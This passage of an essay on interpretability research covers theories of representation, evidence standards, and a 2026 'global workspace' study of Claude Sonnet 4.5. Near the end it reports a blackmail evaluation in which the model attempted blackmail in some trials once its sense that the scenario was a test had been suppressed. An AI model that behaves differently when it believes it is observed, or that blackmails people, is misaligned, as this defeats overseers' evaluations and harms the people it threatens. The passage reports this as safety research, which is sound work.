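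Structural theories hold that a state represents something by preserving the relations within it, as a map preserves the relative positions of towns. This requirement is demanding for cities or character counts but almost empty for grammatical number in English, which has only two values that any two distinct points can stand for. Something other than resemblance must also determine which point stands for "plural".

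In pragmatic theories, representation depends on an interpreter. If a researcher uses the direction to read off whether the subject is singular or plural, the direction represents grammatical number for that researcher, and a wrong reading is an error relative to that purpose. Baker and colleagues illustrate the idea of a usable format with an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for people who have the key.

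| Theory | Nothing later reads the direction | High for "The key to the cabinets" | Same weights by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (strict) | Represents | Not an error | Represents |
| Teleological (classical) | Does not represent | Error, if its function is to track the subject | Does not represent |
| Structural | Can represent | Depends on what fixes the mapping | Can represent |
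| Pragmatic | Represents, for a researcher who uses it | Error, for the researcher's purpose | Represents, for the same researcher |

All four theories can agree that a direction represents number when training produced it, later layers use it and it tracks the subject correctly. They disagree about leftover information, mistakes and unusual histories. These disagreements hardly matter for most engineering purposes, but they do matter when someone claims that a model "knows" the right answer even though it gives a wrong one.

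### Content that researchers assume

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that researchers conflate two meanings of "representation". In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI, a representation is an internal state that affects behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a model represents a target by resembling or corresponding to it. Duede accepts that networks represent in the functional sense. A whole network also represents its target in the relational sense, because its inputs and outputs stand for states of that target. But this doesn't show that individual units or layers stand for parts of the target. He therefore compares networks to highly idealised scientific models, such as simulations that predict a fluid's flow by treating it as points on a grid, although real fluids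 contain no grid.

One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy of formation of materials. Its developers reported that early layers grouped chemical elements and later layers responded to interactions between elements, which they took as evidence that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede objects that they assume what they should prove. Each layer transforms the previous one, so at most it represents that layer, much as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting and not the orchard.

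The objection works well against conclusions drawn only from looking at activations. It is less convincing when researchers can read a quantity from the activations in new cases and then show by intervening that the network uses it, as they did with the coordinates of American cities in the small network described earlier. Duede also considers that every unit might help represent everything, which would leave no reason to expect meaningful units. The small agreement circuits count against this as a general description of language models. Neither result shows that most of a large model's activity can be interpreted this way, so his point about the burden of proof still holds.

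### Errors that the system can detect

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) think that causal and teleological theories of representation are both too permissive. In a row of dominoes, the second tile's fall indicates the first tile's fall and triggers the third, but it doesn't represent anything. Evolution shaped the intestines to sense food and push it along, yet they don't represent food either. A mechanical explanation is enough in both cases. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose that a state represents something only if the system itself could discover that the state was wrong. For example, you can mistake a rope for a snake because you expect a snake to move and bite, and you may later notice that the rope does neither.

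Their example of such a representation is the concept of salt, which consists of patterns of elements that should occur together, such as "looking" with "white" and "tasting" with "salty". A pattern applies if at least half of its elements are present. The system may infer salt if at least one pattern applies, every pattern that applies is complete, and nothing unexpected occurs. Seeing white grains is enough at first, but if the system then tastes them and they aren't salty, the second pattern applies but is incomplete, so the system drops the hypothesis. In a small simulated network, separate error units signalled missing and unexpected elements.

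By this standard, ordinary feed-forward networks don't represent anything. If a network classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue that it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it only detects wrinkles, and the wrinkles are there. The standard seems too strict for simple animals, which may snap at the wrong object all their lives without noticing. But it does suggest a useful experiment. After "The sheep in the field", a language model might treat the subject as singular and then read "are". If some internal signal marks the mismatch and later activations switch to plural, the model has something like a hypothesis about grammatical number that evidence can overturn. The experiment needs a model that reads the sentence token by token, because a single pass over one token could not show this.

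### Reading a feature and changing it

"The model represents number linearly" is also less precise than it sounds. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that linear representation is a family of claims about different mathematical objects:

- **Displacement.** Changing singular to plural moves the activation by a roughly constant vector v.
- **Readout.** A vector w gives the feature's value through the product w·h.
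- **Sum.** The activation is a weighted sum of feature directions.
- **Subspace.** The feature occupies a line, a plane or a larger flat space, as with the circle of weekdays.

A displacement v and a readout w are both lists of d numbers, but they behave differently when the axes change. If every activation h becomes Ah, for an invertible matrix A, then v becomes Av, while w has to become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w) to give the same reading. For example, v = (1, 1) and w = (0.5, 0.5) point the same way. If A doubles the first coordinate, they become (2, 1) and (0.25, 0.5). Their dot product is still 1, so adding the displacement still raises the reading by 1, but their cosine has fallen from 1 to 0.8.

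Under a rotation, v and w change in the same way and keep their angle. So whether the angle means anything depends on which changes of axes leave the network's outputs the same, and this differs from place to place. In standard attention, the score is the product of a query vector and a key vector. One can multiply all the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys without changing a single score. Angles between directions in the query space are therefore facts about one way of writing down the weights, and not about what the model computes. (Rotary position encoding, a common way of telling attention where tokens are, allows fewer such changes, but angles still aren't fixed in general.)

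The difference between v and w matters when an experimenter removes a feature. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy", the readout vector (1, −1) gives the value of "cat" exactly. If both features have the value 1, the activation is (2, 1). Applying the amnesic formula with this readout gives (1.5, 1.5), which removes "cat" but raises "happy" from 1 to 1.5. Subtracting the "cat" direction instead gives (1, 1), which removes "cat" and leaves "happy" at 1. A change in behaviour after amnesic probing may therefore come from a feature that the experimenter didn't mean to change.

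Yao and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in work on refusal. Andy Arditi and others computed the difference between two average activations and used it in two ways. They added this difference vector to activations, where its length matters, and they removed the component of activations along it, where its length and sign don't matter. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and others presented both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues don't dispute either result, but they argue that the two experiments support different claims and that connecting those claims requires a further argument.

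### Six levels of claims

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, which makes it easier to see how much an experiment supports. The table pairs each of the first five levels with the closest result described so far, and the last level with a result explained below.

| Level | Claim | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a stated method that ignores the activation | The sizes of activations in GPT-2 and Pythia identify a sentence's topic better than guessing, though poorly |
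| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature's value within a stated error | A linear probe accurately reads the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature's own direction from activations, up to order, sign and scale | Partial success on artificial data, where autoencoders can miss most of the known features |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | The small city network loses little accuracy when it keeps only the coordinates |
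| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Manipulating subject number in BERT changes how it conjugates verbs |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that nobody used to build it | Induction heads in small transformers |

A level doesn't always require the one below it. Level 2 also doesn't guarantee level 3, because a probe can read a feature's value without revealing its direction, as in the example with "cat" and "happy". Level 4 doesn't guarantee level 6, because a reconstruction can preserve the output while computing it in another way.

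The induction-head result shows the kind of evidence that level 6 requires, although it concerns attention heads instead of single features. After a text such as "A B C A B", many models predict C. In a two-layer transformer with only attention, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. A head in the second layer, the induction head, then attends from the last B to the position after the earlier B, which holds C. If this account is right, a one-layer model fails because it has no earlier head to do the copying. Catherine Olsson and others tested this in 2022 by building the copying step into the attention calculation. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then learned to use earlier context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it earlier in training.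 In larger models with MLPs, the mechanism is more complicated and the evidence for this account is weaker.

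## What would count as explaining how a model works

Researchers could agree on a network's units and what each one represents and still not know how the network gets from its input to its answer. People judge explanations of that process by different standards. Some want an explanation to predict accurately what the model will do on new inputs. Others want compression, a description that preserves the model's behaviour but is much shorter than the model. An explanation might also have to follow the steps the model actually takes, or help people control the model.

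An explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a network has two hidden units and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of its input. Someone who has seen only its inputs and outputs might say that it squares x and takes the square root. That account is short and predicts every output, but it gets the steps wrong. When x is −3, the hidden units output 0 and 3, and nothing in the network equals 9. The account also doesn't help someone who wants to change the network. Removing the second unit makes the output 0 for every negative input, which the squaring account doesn't predict.

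A complete list of the weights has the opposite problem, since it reproduces every step but is no shorter than the model. People can also control a model without understanding it well. For example, someone may know a direction in activation space that reliably makes a model refuse requests, yet be unable to predict which ordinary requests the model will refuse.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat an explanation as a compression that helps people understand. For example, a pendulum's equation and starting conditions can replace a long table of its positions and also predict positions that nobody has measured. A zip file is also shorter than the original, but it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the contents.

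### Matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. An explanation E of a model M implies activations sᵢ at each layer i, where M has actual activations xᵢ. The closer sᵢ is to xᵢ across all layers, for inputs from a distribution D, the more explanatorily faithful E is. The squaring account of the small network is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

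The definition doesn't specify how to measure closeness, and plain distance can mislead. Suppose a layer's activation is (100, 1) and the next layer uses only the second number. An explanation that gives (100, 0) is off by 1 but leads to the wrong answer, while one that gives (90, 1) is off by 10 but leads to the right one. An explanation in words, such as "the model counts characters", also needs a translation into activations before anyone can compare it with the model. If the translation is flexible enough, almost any explanation will seem to match.

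Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the ideal target of explanation is the model's own computations over the representations it has learned, which they call its "ur-explanation". They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the project of finding causal explanations inside networks, can't succeed unless this conjecture is true.

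The principle is hard to refute, because any failure could just mean that nobody has found the right explanation yet. It would be easier to test if it came with a limit on the explanation's length and a measure of how well the explanation helps people predict the model. Less demanding projects, such as monitoring a model for signs of deception, don't depend on the principle, because they don't require anyone to understand the whole algorithm.

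### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions and reporting all of them, not only the favourable ones:

- **Attribution faithfulness.** Do a method's importance scores for components agree with what happens when researchers replace those components' activations?
- **Completeness.** How much of the behaviour do the chosen components account for? (A high value is good here, unlike in the agreement circuits described earlier.)
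- **Stability.** Does the finding survive new random seeds, small changes in settings and paraphrased inputs?
- **Causal validity.** Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- **Human interpretability.** Do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it?

The proposed formulas need care. One measure of completeness replaces a layer's activations with a method's reconstruction and compares the loss L with the loss when the activations are ablated, for example set to zero:

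loss recovery = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

If the loss is 2 for the original model, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 after ablation, the score is 0.95, even though the rise from 2 to 2.4 increases the model's perplexity by about half, from 7.4 to 11.0. The same reconstruction would score only 0.8 if ablation raised the loss to 4 instead of 10.

Specificity has a similar problem. It is the size of a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. A component with an effect of 3 on the target and 0.5 on each control behaviour scores 0.75 with two controls but 0.38 with ten. Barez and colleagues say that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary.

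The five dimensions do not include compression. An explanation that names the whole network as the responsible component would be fully sufficient and complete, and would fail only on specificity and the tests with people. A limit on the length of explanations would rule it out directly.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understood. Their simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, had 3,510 transistors. Its "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, they could record every transistor at every moment.

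First they removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some transistors were necessary for only one game because they do a small general job, such as part of an addition, that only that game happened to use in the test. A careless researcher could have wrongly concluded that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong.

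Other methods also found structure. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip resembled brain recordings. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to a few patterns, some of the patterns matched the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but someone who didn't already know the design would have struggled to tell what they were for.

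None of the analyses recovered the explanation an engineer would give, in which transistors form logic gates, and gates form registers and adders. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between these parts. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure but didn't meaningfully describe this hierarchy.

The transistors are the chip's real units, so the experiment shows that having the right units is not enough to explain how the chip works. It also shows how a causal test can mislead. If these three games were the only behaviours tested, a "Donkey Kong transistor" would score perfectly on both necessity and specificity under the formulas of Barez and colleagues. It would fail on sufficiency, and testing more programs would probably lower its specificity.

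Neural networks may be easier to explain than the chip in some ways. A network's weights hold what it has learned, whereas the games were stored outside the chip, so no transistor could contain anything about Donkey Kong. A chip also uses the same transistors for different purposes from one moment to the next, while the activation at a given layer and token in a transformer always belongs to the same stage of the computation. Researchers can also now swap activations between runs as well as remove parts.

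In other ways, networks are harder to explain than the 6502. The chip's designers gave it separate parts with clear jobs, but nothing in training keeps a network's parts separate unless this helps performance. A large model also has billions of weights, while the chip has a few thousand transistors. Above all, Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked, so they could tell that their results didn't explain it. Researchers who study a language model can't check their results this way because nobody has the plans for the model.

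### Is there a short explanation to find?

Sceptics doubt that a large model has an explanation people could grasp. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that such an explanation would have to be a billion times shorter than the model. The weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits into human short-term memory is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If that much compression were possible, according to the commentary, the model itself could probably be far smaller. The commentary adds that compression loses rare cases, which are often where the risks lie.

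It also cites past results in the field. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, but the components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument from size shows convincingly that a complete explanation of a model won't fit in one paragraph, but few researchers expect it to. Much of a model's size may come from the facts it stores, and an explanation of how the model looks up facts doesn't have to list them. In the same way, one sentence can explain how to use a dictionary with 100,000 entries. The argument is stronger for skills that seem to consist mostly of exceptions. AI Frontiers quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2018 that if there were simple rules for telling whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

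Another reply is that a system can be explained at several levels, as in biology. Biologists explain the heart as a pump, its beat by the electrical activity of cells, and that activity by proteins that let ions through the cell membrane. Each description is short, and a doctor can move to a lower level when the higher one fails. Biologists don't have to follow every molecule. AI Frontiers uses the same fact to argue the opposite, that researchers should start from high-level patterns instead of neurons and circuits. It recommends representation engineering, which finds and changes directions that correspond to traits such as honesty.

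Both sides accept several levels of description, but they disagree about whether anyone needs to connect the levels. Without a connection, it is hard to tell when a high-level description will stop working. The objection about rare cases also applies to a direction for honesty at least as much as to a circuit, because the direction is an even shorter description.

### Complete mechanisms or useful results

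The same disagreement has produced two research programmes. Researchers in ambitious interpretability aim for a complete account of a network's mechanisms. Those in pragmatic interpretability test whether a method works better than the alternatives on a set task, such as detecting harmful requests.

According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team described a broader move from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems with measurable results. The same month,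 Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering whole networks.

The pragmatic standard has the advantage that a method can fail it quickly, as sparse autoencoders did. But it can't settle what activation patterns represent. If a simple probe detects harmful requests better than an autoencoder, we know which tool to use for that job, but not which of them, if either, describes the model's own features. Success on a given task may also depend on a coincidence in the test data. We would need to know something about the mechanism to tell whether the method will keep working on different data.

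### The global-workspace study

In July 2026, Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared, limited-capacity space where many brain processes can use it. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts this accessible activity with automatic processing such as breathing control. The study makes no claim about whether models have subjective experience.

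Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed how a small change to the residual stream h at one token affects the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, rescaling it and applying the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each token therefore has a direction in every layer. The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few of these directions, with positive weights.

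One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps made Sonnet 4.5 give the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time.

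The "spider" direction might simply contain some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect earlier in the network. They also built a separate vector for each unspoken concept without using the lens. The part of this vector inside the J-space typically explained only 10–15% of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also kept the J-space part from changing in response.

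The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what random directions would explain. An explanation could therefore match the rest perfectly and still be unfaithful, because it would miss the part that determines the answer.

### What the theory predicted

The theory predicts that tasks such as reporting and multi-step reasoning need the workspace and that routine tasks don't. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

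The researchers also repeated the line-breaking task from the earlier study of character counts. While the model was continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions didn't move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the number of characters, numbers appeared, and swapping the directions changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the character count may need two descriptions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it lies on a curve that the model uses for line breaks, and in Sonnet 4.5, word-like directions carry it when the model has to report the count.

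Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position produced a similar split between tasks. With the most extensive removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

It is often unclear which predictions came before the results, but one case is documented. Anthropic invited outside comments on its paper, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the first draft lacked evidence of "ignition". In the brain, ignition is a sudden switch to one interpretation when a stimulus becomes strong enough. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, proposed testing for it with inputs of graded strength. The Anthropic team later gave the model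 blends of two country names. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply.

The theory passed this test, but other theories might have passed it too. A network that has to decide which word it is reading could develop sharp switches without any shared workspace. The prediction of limited capacity is weaker still, because it doesn't specify a limit. It fits all the researchers' counts, which were about 25 active directions at a time, about six words from a list of unrelated ones, and one or two in any single layer.

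### What the study leaves unexplained

In the same collection of comments, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues separate three claims: that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report, that these representations form a unified stream, and that the stream has the structure the neuroscientific theory describes, with specialised modules that all receive the same information. They find strong support for the first claim and want more evidence for the other two.

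Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to replicate parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The results on multilingual text and misspelled words replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in the replication. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the replication doesn't confirm that Qwen computes the two separately.

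Nanda also points out that the lens finds variables, not algorithms. It shows that the model holds "spider" before it produces "8", but not which weights turn one into the other. The study does examine some weights and reports that certain attention heads specialise in copying J-space content between tokens, but this still falls well short of a step-by-step account. The lens can represent only concepts that have their own token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

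The study does better by the pragmatic standard. In a test that gives a model a reason to blackmail someone, Sonnet 4.5 never did so in 180 trials. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of trials in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nanda warns that the removal may work partly by keeping the model from writing such words in its reasoning. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour than for confirming them, and he expects many of the suggestions to be false alarms.

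### Predictions that could fail

A description of activations explains more if some result would count against it. For example, the atomic theory of sparse features made three testable predictions. The table gives one such prediction for each of the main descriptions.

| Description | Prediction that could fail | Measurement needed | Made so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | A neuron with a label responds only to that thing, and removing it harms nothing else | Weak and strong activations on varied text, then removal and many unrelated tasks | Partly; some Llama neurons with a clear role also had others |
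| Distributed | Removing any one neuron slightly weakens many abilities and destroys none | Removal of neurons one by one, across many tasks | In a small network from 1986, where it usually held; not settled for large models |
| Sparse | Dictionary elements reappear across dictionaries more often in a trained network than in an untrained copy | The same stability tests on both networks | For trained embedding models; the comparison with untrained copies is open |
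| Heavy-tailed | Single coordinates have heavy tails, and the strongest activations say more about the input than all the others | A separate fit for each coordinate, and decoders that see only strong or only weak activations | Partly; the main fits to language models pool the coordinates |
| Curved | Moving an activation gradually along the curve changes the output gradually | Small steps along the curve during real tasks | Yes for weekdays in Llama, where early layers failed; for character counts, replacing one count with another changed the line breaks |

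The prediction for distributed codes has to be stated in terms of neurons, because a rotation can make any local code look distributed. The prediction for heavy tails has to be about a specific distribution. The workspace study reports that the kurtosis of J-lens scores is near zero in the first third of the layers and then rises, so a few words score far above the rest. Dehaene and Naccache describe this as "spiky" activity and suggest that it may be how a continuous system imitates discrete symbols. But this kurtosis is measured on scores over the vocabulary, and the model's neurons could produce the same scores whether or not their own activations are heavy-tailed.
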